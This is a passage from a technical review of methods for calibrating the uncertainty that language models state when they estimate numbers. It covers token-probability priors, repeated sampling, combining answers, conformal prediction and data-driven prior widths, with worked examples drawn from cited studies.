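Training improved every format, with much larger gains on open-ended questions. On multiple choice, the untrained model with the full list was better calibrated than the trained model with a single confidence. The reward is highest when the model states its confidence honestly, but the model still has to find a way of reasoning that leads it to do so. Wang and colleagues conclude that a model has difficulty discovering the best approach through training alone, at least at the sizes they were able to test.

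Likewise, if the reward for a numerical estimate is minus the information content, the best standard deviation is the one that matches the model's errors. Suppose a model can write either 0.1 or 0.3 as the standard deviation of its estimate of a correlation. When the estimate is off by 0.02, the reward is 1.08 nats higher for writing 0.1 than for writing 0.3. When it is off by 0.3, the reward is 2.90 nats lower. If these were the only two error sizes, writing 0.1 would give a higher average reward only if fewer than about 27% of the errors were 0.3.

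Under this reward, a model that can't tell easy questions from hard ones would learn to state the same spread for every question. With errors of the size assumed for GPT-4o, that spread would be about 0.33, which is a better default than 0.1. A model that can tell the questions apart would score higher. In the earlier example of easy and hard correlations, stating the right spread for each half improved the average score by 0.44 nats over a constant 0.33.

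The harder problem is whether such training carries over to unfamiliar tasks. Wang and colleagues report robust performance on datasets outside the training domain, including MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects. This is good evidence that the training carries over for confidence in discrete answers, but a numerical spread, unlike confidence, depends on the units and size of the quantity being estimated. A default spread of 0.33 learned on correlations would be meaningless for salaries in dollars and too narrow for the coefficients in Zou and Liu's breast cancer problem, which have a root-mean-square size of 1.13.

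The training questions would also need answers the model hasn't memorised. Otherwise its errors would be tiny, and the reward would teach it to write narrow spreads. Renda and colleagues' averages for randomly defined groups could help, because few of them appear in print and the program that writes each question also has the answer for scoring the reply.

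## Taking the spread from token probabilities or repeated answers

An analyst who can't retrain a model can ignore the standard deviation it writes and calculate one from its token probabilities or from repeated answers. Neither method prompts the model with the term "standard deviation", so the model can't answer with a number it habitually writes after that term. But both methods measure how much the model's answers vary, which may have little to do with how wrong they are.

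### From digits to a prior

Gong and Castro Fernandez used GPT-4o's token probabilities to build what they call the Logit-based Calibrated Prior. (Logits are the scores that the softmax turns into probabilities.) Their prompt asks only for the correlation, in a fixed format that lets software find where the number starts and ends. The rest is arithmetic:

1. At each position in the number, list the likeliest tokens and their probabilities.
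2. Join one token from each position in every possible way, and drop any string that isn't a number between −1 and 1.
3. Multiply the token probabilities in each string.
4. Add together the probabilities of strings with the same value, such as "0.65" and ".65".
5. Divide by the total so that the probabilities add up to 1.
6. Replace each value with a normal curve centred on it, weighted by the value's probability. All the curves have the same standard deviation, σ.
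7. Cut off the sum of the curves at −1 and 1, and rescale it so that its area is 1.

If rⱼ is a value and pⱼ its probability, the resulting density is

f(r) = (1/Z) Σⱼ pⱼ N(r; rⱼ, σ²), for r between −1 and 1

where N(r; rⱼ, σ²) is the normal density at r with mean rⱼ and variance σ², and Z is the area under the curves between −1 and 1.

The multiplication in step 3 is a shortcut. All the probabilities come from one reply, so those for the later digits depend on the tokens the model had already written. The method reuses these probabilities for numbers that begin differently, although they might have been different after another beginning. Checking each beginning separately would require more runs of the model, and the method's appeal is that it needs only one per correlation.

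Suppose that, for the weather stations, GPT-4o gives "0.5" a probability of 36%, "0.50" 9%, "0.6" 27% and "0.4" 18%, with the remaining 10% on strings that aren't valid correlations. Merging the two ways of writing 0.5 and dividing by 0.90 leaves three values: 0.4 with probability 0.2, 0.5 with probability 0.5, and 0.6 with probability 0.3. Their mean is 0.51 and their standard deviation is 0.07, even narrower than the 0.1 GPT-4o usually writes.

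The smoothing in step 6 widens this distribution, so the choice of σ matters a great deal. One option is a standard formula for smoothing data, Scott's rule, which Gong and Castro Fernandez adapted as a baseline:

σ = 1.06 × (standard deviation of the values) × n^(−1/5)

Here n is the effective number of values. The usual formula, 1/Σpⱼ², gives n = 2.6 and σ = 0.06 in the example. For their own method, they instead searched for the σ that gave the best average information content on 300 correlations with known values, none of them in the test, and got 0.4.

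The table shows how each choice affects the three-value example. The last three columns give the information content in nats for different true correlations.

| σ | 95% interval | Truth 0.5 | Truth 0.3 | Truth 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | 0.33 to 0.68 | −1.42 | 1.07 | 12.21 |
| 0.4 | −0.31 to 0.96 | −0.10 | 0.03 | 0.41 |

The narrow curves score 1.3 nats better if the true correlation is 0.5 and almost 12 nats worse if it is 0.1. In all three cases, the wide curves score better than the uniform density (0.69 nats).

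### How much the tuned width contributes

Across the 2,096 pairs, Scott's rule gave a median σ of 0.08. Its 95% intervals contained 59.9% of the observed correlations, and its average information content was 1.73 nats, so it did worse than the uniform density. Setting σ to 0.4 raised coverage to 89.2% and lowered the average information content to 0.27 nats.

Both versions start from the same token probabilities, so the whole improvement comes from σ. Scott's rule assumes that the values are independent observations of the quantity being estimated. The numbers that one model might write are not independent observations of it, and Gong and Castro Fernandez give this as their reason for tuning σ on known correlations.

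When σ is 0.4, the token probabilities contribute little to the spread. By the law of total variance, the variance before the cut at −1 and 1 is σ² plus the variance of the values. In the example, that is 0.16 plus 0.0049, so the token probabilities account for 3% of the variance. For a pair with the median σ under Scott's rule, they would account for roughly 4 to 8%, assuming an effective number of values between 2 and 10.

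The comparison with the standard deviations that GPT-4o wrote is less clear-cut. Switching from those to token probabilities smoothed by Scott's rule raised coverage by 11 percentage points, and tuning σ raised it by another 29. The switch accounts for more of the gain in information content, 2.37 nats compared with 1.46 for tuning. But these figures depend on the order of the two changes. Tuning might have achieved nearly all of that gain without the switch, because a normal forecast with errors of the size assumed for GPT-4o scores about 0.31 nats when its standard deviation is right, close to the full method's 0.27.

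A direct test would be to give every pair a normal prior centered on GPT-4o's estimate, with the same tuned standard deviation for all pairs. The baselines don't include this prior, only the uniform density, the written standard deviations and Scott's rule. If this prior performed as well as the full method, analysts could get the same benefit from models whose token probabilities they can't see.

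Gong and Castro Fernandez justify using token probabilities partly by pointing out that a statistical test rejected a normal distribution for almost every pair. Smoothing with a σ of 0.4 removes most of the non-normal shape, because normal curves that wide and only 0.1 apart merge into nearly a single normal curve. The token probabilities could still matter when the model divides its probability between a positive and a negative correlation. If it gave −0.5 and 0.5 equal probability, the standard deviation before the cut would be 0.64, and a constant width of 0.4 would be too small.

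For most pairs, though, the prior is about equally wide whether the columns are obvious or obscure. The tuned σ corrects the average overconfidence but does little to help an analyst find the worst estimates. Gong and Castro Fernandez also say that it needs to be tuned again whenever the model, the way of asking or the type of quantity changes.

They report one result with a changed prompt, in which fictional contexts reversed the usual correlations. The 95% intervals contained 92.9% of the 84 reversed values, at an average of 0.25 nats. This is mildly encouraging, but the test used only pairs whose sign GPT-4o had originally predicted correctly. Also, the "true" values were only the original correlations with the sign flipped, since the fictional worlds have no data.

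### Token probabilities for powers of ten

Epstein and colleagues tried a simpler version on their Fermi questions. They asked GPT-4o-mini for the exponent as a single integer, took the probabilities of the most likely first tokens and rescaled them to sum to 1. To form a 90% interval, they collected integers from most to least probable until their combined probability exceeded 90%, then used the range from the smallest to the largest.

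| Nominal level | Coverage, written intervals | Coverage, token probabilities | Interval score, written intervals | Interval score, token probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 63% | 85% | 27.9 | 33.3 |
| 95% | 59% | 89% | 55.6 | 52.7 |
| 99% | 64% | 90% | 237.6 | 191.0 |

Coverage improved at every level, but the interval score, for which lower is better, got worse at 90%, probably because the new intervals were very wide. The score adds 20 points for each power of ten by which a 90% interval misses, and 200 for a 99% interval. If the intervals and the misses were about the same at both levels, the 90% and 99% scores imply an average width of about 16 powers of ten for the token probabilities and about 5 for the written intervals. The penalty for missing is large enough to justify the extra width at 99%, but not at 90%.

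The way the interval is built may explain some of its width. Suppose the model assigns probabilities of 50% to 13, 30% to 12 and 12% to 4. The 90% interval then runs from 4 to 13, although the numbers from 5 to 11 have a combined probability of at most 8%. Using only the first token could also cause misses. If the minus sign is a separate token, the first token's probabilities don't show which negative exponent would have followed it.

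It is also unclear how much of the improvement comes from the token probabilities alone. Epstein and colleagues describe flattening or sharpening the probabilities by an amount fitted to the training questions, but also say that the method needs no questions set aside for calibration. If the reported intervals include this adjustment, some of the gain comes from known answers, as it did for the correlations. Widening the written intervals with conformal prediction, which uses known answers, gave better scores than the token probabilities at all three levels.

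Epstein and colleagues could apply the method only to GPT-4o-mini, because the services for the other two commercial models didn't return enough token probabilities. They add that the method's results are sensitive to temperature and prompt length, and that its coverage isn't guaranteed.

Token probabilities are not always better calibrated than the uncertainty a model states in writing, as *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out. For opinion surveys, *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) reports earlier findings that token probabilities are usually much more concentrated on a few answers than real people's opinions are, and that asking the model to write a percentage for each answer worked better. Those studies concern how opinions vary in a population, not how little the model knows, but they are a reason to test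 both methods on each new task.

### Repeating the same error

Suppose an analyst asks a model for the weather-station correlation three times and gets 0.48, 0.50 and 0.52, with a standard deviation of about 0.02. If the true correlation is 0.1, each answer is off by about 0.4. The small spread shows only that this model reliably answers near 0.5 when given this prompt. It doesn't measure epistemic uncertainty, because a model can lack a fact and still give the same wrong answer every time.

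Averaging the answers doesn't help much either if they share an error. Suppose each of K answers has an error with variance s², and any two errors have correlation c. The variance of their sum is made up of K variances of s² and K(K − 1) covariances of cs². Dividing by K² gives the variance of the average error:

s² × [c + (1 − c)/K]

If the errors are independent, c is zero and the variance is s²/K, as in the formula for a standard error. But with c = 0.95, averaging twenty answers still leaves 95% of the variance. An error of 0.33 would fall only to 0.32, compared with 0.07 if the errors were independent. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), a study of Fermi questions, credits the general point to Clemen and Winkler, who showed in 1986 that positively correlated forecasts carry less information than the same number of independent forecasts.

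Zou and Liu measured how similar the errors are when a model proposes regression coefficients. They subtracted the true coefficients from each set of answers and correlated the resulting lists of errors. The correlations were between 0.93 and 0.99 for repeated draws, including draws from different companies' models, and between 0.92 and 0.99 for paraphrased prompts.

They then averaged up to 20 draws from Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and measured the distance between the average and the true coefficients. For the partly simulated California house prices, the distance was 1.15 with one draw and 1.16 with 20. If the draws' errors had been independent, averaging 20 of them would have reduced the distance to about 0.26. For diabetes progression, the distance was 0.72 with one draw and with 20.

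Rounding to multiples of 0.05 doesn't explain the similarity. When Zou and Liu added random noise the size of the rounding steps, the correlation for the house prices only fell from 0.990 to 0.989. A better explanation for the house prices is that the models tend to report how each feature is related to the price on its own. Removing this common component reduced the correlations between different models' errors from 0.96–0.99 to 0.09–0.78. In the test with random coefficients, the correlations stayed above 0.95 after it was removed.

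Shared ignorance can make models' errors highly correlated even if the models share no false belief, and averaging their answers can't remove it. Two models that answered zero for every coefficient would have perfectly correlated errors, because each error would be the true coefficient with its sign reversed.

There is less evidence for the strongest models. Claude Opus 4.7 was sampled only three times per problem, and the twenty-draw experiment used one small model. Zou and Liu say they expect shared errors between frontier models to persist but have not tested this.

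### Rephrasing the request

Repeated answers to the same prompt might share errors caused by its wording. Capstick, Krishnan and Barnaghi (2024), in *AutoElicit*, vary the wording when they ask for priors on regression coefficients. They wrote one set of instructions and one request, had a language model rephrase each ten times, and paired the results to get 100 prompts. Each prompt produced a mean and a standard deviation for every coefficient. The prior is a mixture of the 100 normal distributions, with random weights that add to 1.

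Their priors improved predictions when data were scarce. The most practical test was detecting urinary tract infections in people with dementia from sensors in their homes, using a private dataset of 78 people and 371 labelled days. With the language model's prior, about 15 labels were enough to reach the best accuracy achieved with a standard normal prior. This would have saved 220 days of collecting labels in the actual study.

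This is good evidence that the priors contained useful information, but not that their widths were right. Capstick and colleagues judged the priors by the resulting predictions, and a good centre can improve predictions even when the stated spread is too small. A standard normal prior is also easy to improve on. When Zou and Liu compared elicited priors with classical methods that set the prior's width from the data, the elicited priors often had little or no advantage.

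The rephrasing itself seems to add little. Capstick and colleagues report that the priors changed less and less as they added prompts. Zou and Liu averaged 60 draws from 20 paraphrases written by a model, and the average was no closer to the truth.

Gong and Castro Fernandez adapted their request for a mean and a standard deviation from this method, but used one reply per pair instead of a mixture. A mixture would have widened GPT-4o's priors only if rephrasing had changed its estimates a lot, because the variance of a mixture is the average of the stated variances plus the variance of the means. If every stated standard deviation is 0.1, the means would need a standard deviation of 0.31 for the mixture's standard deviation to reach 0.33.

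Rewording a prompt doesn't supply a missing fact, so there is little reason for the estimates to scatter that much. Changing an assumption might spread them more. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* cites research in which a second guess improved the average of a person's guesses more when the person reconsidered from a different premise. For the weather stations, an analyst could name a different country in each prompt and mix the answers, so that the prior includes the variation between countries.

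### Asking other models

Different models may know different things, so comparing their answers could reveal an error that one model repeats. Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, tested this with five open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on ten tasks, including answering questions, translating and summarising. They measured how much a model's answers differ in meaning from each other, and how much they differ from other models' answers. They then subtracted the first measure from the second to estimate epistemic uncertainty.

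When answers are numbers, an analyst could measure the difference between two of them as half their squared distance. The average difference between two answers from the same model is then the variance of its answers. If two models' answers have the same variance, subtracting it from the average difference between one model's answers and the other's leaves their disagreement, which is half the squared distance between their means. If one model always outputs 0.5 and another always outputs 0.7, each has zero variance, but their disagreement is 0.02.

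Hamidieh and colleagues found that, among the 5% of cases where a model's own answers varied least, the other models disagreed with it significantly more when it was wrong. Combining this disagreement with the variation in the model's own answers separated right from wrong answers better than that variation alone, even with the same total number of answers. Adding disagreement helped most on tasks with one correct answer.

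Agreement between models is less informative, because they often make the same mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on multiple-choice questions. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%.

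Models that give different answers can still be wrong in the same direction. If the true correlation is 0.1, answers of 0.5 and 0.7 are both too high. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) therefore distinguishes the spread of a group's estimates from the independence of their errors, and averaging relies on the independence. The errors of more capable models may be less independent, since *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* cites two studies from 2025 that found them more strongly correlated.

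### Multiplying or mixing the answers

Once an analyst has several means and standard deviations, combining them the wrong way can make the overconfidence much worse. One option is to multiply the normal densities, which statisticians call logarithmic pooling. If answer k has mean mₖ and variance vₖ, the product is a normal distribution with

1/v = Σₖ 1/vₖ and m = v × Σₖ mₖ/vₖ

With K answers of equal variance, the variance of the product is 1/K of the original. This is the correct calculation for answers with independent errors and no earlier information, because each answer is then new evidence. The mixture treats the answers as alternatives:

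m = average of the mₖ

v = average of the vₖ + variance of the mₖ

Its variance doesn't shrink as answers are added, and it grows if they disagree.

Suppose the true correlation is 0.1, but a model's answers centre on 0.5 and scatter around it with a standard deviation of 0.05. Each time, the model states a standard deviation of 0.1. Ignoring small movements in the average, the 95% intervals are as follows:

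| Number of answers | Interval after multiplying | Interval after mixing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 to 0.70 | 0.30 to 0.70 |
| 5 | 0.41 to 0.59 | 0.28 to 0.72 |
| 20 | 0.46 to 0.54 | 0.28 to 0.72 |
| 100 | 0.48 to 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.72 |

None of these intervals contains the true value, 0.1, which is four standard deviations away with one answer and eighteen away after multiplying twenty answers. Zou and Liu prove that if all the answers share a fixed bias, the product converges to the wrong value while its variance shrinks as 1/K, so the probability that its interval contains the truth approaches zero.

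The same thing happened with real answers. As the number of draws from Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite rose from 1 to 20, coverage of the multiplied priors' 90% intervals fell from 76% to 10% for diabetes progression, and from 42% to zero for the partly simulated house prices. Coverage with mixing stayed about the same, so mixing neither worsens nor reduces the original overconfidence.

A prior that is too narrow can still lead to better predictions. On the real California data with 20 observations, multiplying two companies' priors gave a root-mean-square prediction error of 1.09, compared with 2.01 for mixing them. Most of that advantage came from a few extreme houses. On houses within the range of the training data, mixing had the lower error, 0.69 compared with 0.74. The regression's 90% intervals covered 40% of the true coefficients after multiplying and 57% after mixing.

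Zou and Liu also tried a method that allows for a separate bias in each model, so that repeated answers from one model no longer count as independent evidence. This worked in a simulation where they knew how much the biases varied between models. With the twenty real draws, all from one model, coverage for diabetes progression still fell from 64% to 12%. No such method can detect a bias that every model shares, because the answers depend only on the sum of the true value and the bias. For example, a true correlation of 0.1 with a bias of 0.4 produces the same answers as a true correlation of 0.5 with no bias. An analyst can tell these cases apart only by checking the models on questions with known answers.

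## Correcting stated spreads with known answers

An analyst who has some questions with known answers can use the model's misses on them to estimate how much wider its intervals should be. The usual method is split conformal prediction. It doesn't require knowing why the intervals are narrow, and it works with any model that writes an interval, even if the model's token probabilities are unavailable. Epstein et al. and Hobor et al. both used it to correct the narrow intervals they had found. For priors, the width can instead be set from the data under analysis.

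### Adding the size of a past miss

The analyst first sets aside n questions with known answers, which must play no part in choosing the prompt, and asks the model for an interval from l to u on each. A question with true value x then gets the score

s = max(l − x, x − u)

A positive score is the distance by which the interval misses. A negative score means that the interval contains the true value, and its size is the distance to the nearer end. For a target coverage of 1 − α, the analyst sorts the scores from lowest to highest and takes the one in position

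k = (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up

The analyst uses this score, q, as the correction, lowering the lower end and raising the upper end by q on every new question. Romano, Patterson and Candès (2019) described this version in *Conformalized Quantile Regression*, and Epstein and colleagues applied it to their Fermi questions.

Suppose a model has estimated the correlation in 19 tables and stated a standard deviation of 0.1 each time, so its 95% intervals extend about 0.2 either side of the estimate. These are invented scores for the 19 tables:

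−0.18, −0.15, −0.12, −0.10, −0.07, −0.05, −0.03, −0.01, 0.02, 0.05, 0.08, 0.11, 0.15, 0.19, 0.24, 0.30, 0.36, 0.40, 0.55

Eight scores are negative, so the intervals contain 42% of the true values. For 90% coverage, k is 0.9 × 20 = 18, and the 18th score is 0.40. A new interval from 0.30 to 0.70 becomes −0.10 to 1.10, which the analyst can cut off at 1. For 95% coverage, k is 19, so the correction is the largest score, 0.55. For 99% coverage, k is 20, but there are only 19 scores. The method needs at least 1/α − 1 known answers, which is 9 for 90% coverage, 19 for 95% and 99 for 99%.

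The method works because, if the new table is of the same kind as the other 19, its score is equally likely to take any of the 20 positions when all the scores are sorted. So it has an 18 in 20 chance of being no larger than the 18th smallest known score, in which case the corrected interval contains the true value. This holds even if the errors aren't normally distributed or the model is poor. A poor model gets a larger correction, and a model whose intervals are too wide gets a negative one, which narrows them.

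Rounding k up makes the coverage slightly higher than the target. If no two scores are equal, the excess is at most 1/n, according to Romano and colleagues. The excess can be larger on Fermi questions, where many scores are equal because the answers and both ends of the interval are whole powers of ten.

### Multiplying the stated width

A fixed addition makes no sense when the questions have different units, because a correction of 5 would be large for a percentage and negligible for a salary in dollars. Hobor and colleagues asked about both, so they scored each miss relative to the width of the stated interval. With m for the model's estimate, the score is

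s = |x − m|/(u − l)

and the corrected interval extends q(u − l) either side of m. The rule for finding q is the same.

In the example with 19 tables, every interval is 0.4 wide and the 18th smallest error is 0.60, so the multiplier is 1.5. An estimate of 0.5 then gets an interval from −0.10 to 1.10, as before. The two versions always agree when the intervals are centred on the estimate and equally wide.

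Adding and multiplying give different results when the stated widths vary. If two intervals are 0.1 and 0.4 wide, adding 0.40 at each end makes them 0.9 and 1.2 wide, so the second is only a third wider than the first. With a multiplier of 1.5 they become 0.3 and 1.2 wide, and the second is still four times as wide as the first. Multiplication is better if the model states wider intervals where its errors are larger, while addition is safer if the stated widths carry little information. Multiplication also can't widen an interval of zero width, which the FermiEval prompt allowed.

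One small test outside language models supports correcting stated spreads by multiplication. *TEMPER* (2026) describes a time-series forecasting model whose 90% intervals covered 54.2% of 24 test cases. A correction scaled by the stated width raised coverage to 95.8% and made the intervals 2.8 times as wide. A correction that ignored the stated width produced the widest intervals but reached only 83.3% coverage. However, the two corrections differed by only three of the 24 forecasts.

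### How much the correction helps

Conformal prediction improved the interval scores of all three commercial models in FermiEval (GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Grok 4 Fast) at every level that Epstein and colleagues scored. The table gives the average for the three models, and lower scores are better.

| Nominal level | Score before | Score after | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29.3 | 21.9 | 25% |
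| 95% | 59.5 | 43.0 | 28% |
| 99% | 292.7 | 118.8 | 59% |

The 54% reduction reported in the paper's abstract matches GPT-4o-mini's result at the 99% level. After the correction, coverage was close to the nominal level for every model. The gain is largest at 99% because the stated intervals hardly widened when the models were prompted for a higher confidence level, and because misses are penalized most heavily at that level.

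An interval can score better after correction and still be too wide to be useful. GPT-4o-mini's corrected score at the 99% level is 109, which could mean that its intervals span many tens of powers of ten on average. A few questions have extreme answers, and a fixed addition large enough to cover most of them also widens the intervals for other questions, such as the one about pennies in Pennsylvania.

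Hobor and colleagues calculated a separate multiplier for every combination of model, reasoning effort and data source. They used 30% of the answers in each combination to find the multiplier and tested it on the other 70%. Coverage was between 9% and 44% before the correction and close to 95% in most combinations afterwards.

They flag combinations with fewer than 15 calibration answers as too small to rely on. DeepSeek-Reasoner at low effort must be among these, since it answered only about 45 of the 400 questions. But 15 is a low threshold, because a 95% guarantee needs at least 19 answers. Using the largest of 15 scores gives average coverage of 15/16, or 94%, and the actual coverage varies a lot with which questions are in the calibration set. It is below 90% whenever all 15 scores fall in the lowest 90% of the score distribution, which has a probability of 0.9¹⁵, or 21%. With the full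 set of 30 answers, this probability is still 4%, and the 95% multiplier is still the largest score, so one strange answer can set the width for a whole group.

The multiplier q was typically between 2 and 5. The corrected interval extends q times the original width on each side, so it is 2q times as wide as the original. The intervals therefore typically had to be 4 to 10 times as wide, rather than the two to five times that Hobor and colleagues conclude. This range is broadly consistent with the factors of about 3.5 for Claude Opus 4.5 and 16 for Claude Haiku 4.5 that the models' original coverage implies.

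Intervals this wide can lose most of their practical value. If a model estimates that 18% of a group has a condition, with an interval from 15% to 21%, a multiplier of 4 widens the interval to 6% to 30%. Some of that width is unnecessary, because the correction widens both sides equally even though the models' estimates in the NHANES health data were mostly too low. An analyst could use some of the known answers to estimate the average error, shift every estimate by that amount, and then find the multiplier from the remaining known answers. If most of the errors go in one direction, the final intervals would be narrower for the same coverage.

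### The new question has to resemble the old ones

The rank argument assumes that the old and new questions are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally probable. A random split of one collection meets this condition. Epstein and colleagues calibrated and tested on questions from the same competition, and Hobor and colleagues split the answers within each data source. Their near-perfect coverage is therefore roughly what should follow mathematically, and it isn't evidence that the correction would work elsewhere. Hobor and colleagues warn that it may not work for groups they didn't calibrate.

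Epstein and colleagues write that the guarantee is unaffected by the model's miscalibration, temperature or "distributional shape". This is correct if the analyst uses the same model and settings throughout, because the guarantee depends only on ranks. It may not hold if the distribution changes between calibration and use. For example, if the errors are normal and turn out twice as large on the new questions, an interval calibrated to 90% covers only 59% of the true values.

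Such changes are easy to make by accident. An analyst might calibrate on public tables and then apply the correction to hospital records, reword the prompt, or switch to a newer version of the model. Calibrating on memorised answers is particularly misleading. Claude Sonnet 5.5's spreads were too wide for the solubilities that models could recall and too narrow for the other molecules, so a correction based on the recalled solubilities would have made the intervals for the other molecules even narrower.

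### Correct on average

Even with exchangeable questions, conformal prediction controls coverage only over the whole collection. Sesia and Candès (2019), in *A comparison of some conformal quantile regression methods*, call such intervals "marginally valid". Suppose the model states the same width for every correlation in the earlier example of easy and hard correlations. Conformal prediction with a 90% target would extend every interval to about 0.59 on either side, which covers practically all of the easy correlations and 80% of the hard ones.

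In *Tail reliability in probabilistic electricity price forecasts* (2026), a neural network's 90% intervals for British electricity prices covered 89.5% of the hours in 2025, and conformal correction raised this to 91.2%. But the correction left coverage unchanged at 51.2% in the 123 hours when the price rose above £150 per megawatt-hour, and at 11.5% in the 52 hours above £200. Updating the correction as new prices came in raised these figures only to 55.3% and 19.2%. Some shortfall is unavoidable, because the study selected those hours by the price that occurred, and even a correct forecaster misses extreme outcomes more often than ordinary ones. However, two other forecasting methods in the study covered considerably more of those hours.

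Conformal prediction also can't repair GPT-4o's default of 0.1, because it only turns a constant 0.1 into a constant 0.3 or 0.4. The analyst gets accurate coverage over many tables but still can't tell which estimates to distrust. A separate correction for each group would help, for example one for columns with clear names and another for columns with obscure ones, but each group would need its own known answers.

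### Letting the data set the width of a prior

A Bayesian analysis needs a whole distribution, which a corrected interval doesn't supply. The simplest choice is a normal prior whose standard deviation is the root-mean-square error on the known answers, 0.35 in the invented example. Gong and Castro Fernandez similarly tuned their smoothing width on known correlations.

In a regression, the analyst may not need known answers, because the data already contain some evidence about whether the language model's estimates are right. Zou and Liu centre the prior on those estimates, discard the language model's standard deviations, and choose the width that maximises the marginal likelihood. The marginal likelihood is the probability density of the observed data, averaged over all the coefficient values the prior allows.

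The calculation is short when the features are standardized and uncorrelated and the noise variance σ² is known. Let zⱼ be the ordinary least-squares estimate of coefficient j from n rows, and mⱼ the model's estimate. The distance from mⱼ to the true coefficient has variance τ² under the prior, and the distance from the true coefficient to zⱼ has variance σ²/n. The gap zⱼ − mⱼ therefore has variance τ² + σ²/n, and the best-fitting value of that sum is the average squared gap. This gives

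τ² = average of (zⱼ − mⱼ)² − σ²/n

or zero if the result is negative. With correlated features, an iterative calculation replaces this formula.

Suppose σ² is 0.5 and there are 20 rows, so σ²/n is 0.025. If the average squared gap is 0.065, τ is 0.2 and the prior gets 38% of the weight in the combined estimate. If the model's centre is poor and the average squared gap is 0.385, τ rises to 0.6 and the prior's weight falls to about 6%. Because τ is calculated from the gaps, a small stated standard deviation doesn't give a wrong centre more weight.

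Zou and Liu's second method is a mixture of a prior around the model's centre and a weak prior centred on zero. Bayes' theorem multiplies the weight of each part by its marginal likelihood, so the data shift weight towards whichever part predicted them better. They tested both methods on the problem with random coefficients, where the centres from Claude Opus 4.7 were bound to be wrong. The table shows how much higher the log-loss of the predictions was after 20 observations than with a weak prior alone.

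| Variance of the weak prior | Model's own spreads | Width set by the data | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.101 | 0.029 | 0.008 |
| 1 | 0.095 | 0.023 | 0.010 |
| 4 | 0.068 | −0.004 | −0.003 |

Measured against a weak prior of variance 1, setting the width from the data cut the harm to about a quarter, and the mixture roughly halved what remained. The size of the reduction depends on which weak prior is used for comparison. The true coefficients came from a distribution with variance 0.36, so a weak prior with variance 0.25 or 1 was already close to the best available. Measured against a weak prior of variance 4, neither method did any measurable harm. There were also too few observations to rule out the wrong centre, and the mixture still gave it a weight of about 0.54.

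This protection makes results worse when the centre is good. The models' own standard deviations did 0.5 to 2.5% better on the partly simulated California prices, the diabetes data and a set of New York house sales from 2026, probably in part because the data give a poor estimate of the width. With ten coefficients, the average squared gap has a standard error of about 45% of its value. The mixture kept 88% of the best gain over a weak prior on the diabetes data and 92% on the New York sales.

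Zou and Liu then tried priors from Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite on 18 further problems, selected by a rule fixed in advance. On an air quality dataset, the prior with the model's own spreads predicted 17.5% worse than the best classical method, and setting the width from the data reduced this gap to 4.3%. On simulated pollen data, whose description left out how the numbers were generated, the gap fell from 57% to 2%. But setting the width from the data also shrank a 7.4% gain on the energy efficiency of buildings to 1.5%.

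They also tested an all-or-nothing rule that uses the model's centre if it is at least as close as zero is to the estimates from a weak prior. This rule selected the harmful air-quality prior every time. In the worst case, its predictions were 13.9% worse than those of the best policy they compared, while the mixture's were never more than 7.5% worse.

A prior that improves predictions can still understate the uncertainty about the coefficients. After 20 observations, 90% intervals from the prior with the data-set width covered between 33% and 71% of the true coefficients on four benchmarks. The model's own spreads did somewhat better, covering 60 to 81%, and the weak prior with variance 1 covered 90 to 94%. One possible cause is that the formula sets τ to zero when the average squared gap happens to be smaller than σ²/n, so the analysis returns the model's estimates with no uncertainty.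 An analyst who wants intervals for the coefficients is therefore better off with the weak prior, even if another prior gives better predictions.

### With no known answers

Without known answers, the analyst can still widen the intervals but can't check whether they are wide enough. To widen a 95% interval, Epstein and colleagues propose asking the same question many times, then taking the 2.5th percentile of the lower ends as the new lower end and the 97.5th percentile of the upper ends as the new upper end.

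If the tunnel explanation is right, this recovers the interval that the model's full distribution F would give. If the slice holds a share β of F, the share below it is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1 − β. The model cuts off α/2 of the slice, so the share of F below its stated lower end varies between αβ/2 and 1 − β + αβ/2. The point that a fraction α/2 of the lower ends fall below is at

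αβ/2 + (α/2)(1 − β) = α/2

which is the correct position, and β has dropped out. The analyst doesn't need to know how narrow the slice is.

The proof holds only if the slice moves at random, and there is little evidence that it does. If a model gives the same interval every time, the percentiles are the ends of that interval, so the method leaves it unchanged. Asking repeatedly also doesn't remove an error that the model makes in every answer. Epstein and colleagues report scores for conformal prediction and for token probabilities but not for this method.

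Borrowing a multiplier from a published study is also risky, because the right one varies so much between models and tasks. A better substitute is to build a calibration set from similar public data, for instance by computing correlations from published tables and checking how far the model's estimates miss. If the analyst's own tables differ in kind from the public ones, the resulting correction is an informed guess with no guarantee.

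When there are no similar cases with known answers to test the model on, it is safest to ignore the model's stated spread. For a regression, that means using a weak prior, or the mixture if there are enough data to weight its parts. For a single correlation in an unseen table, it means using a prior that covers most of the range from −1 to 1. A uniform prior over that range has a standard deviation of 0.58, nearly six times the 0.1 that GPT-4o usually states.
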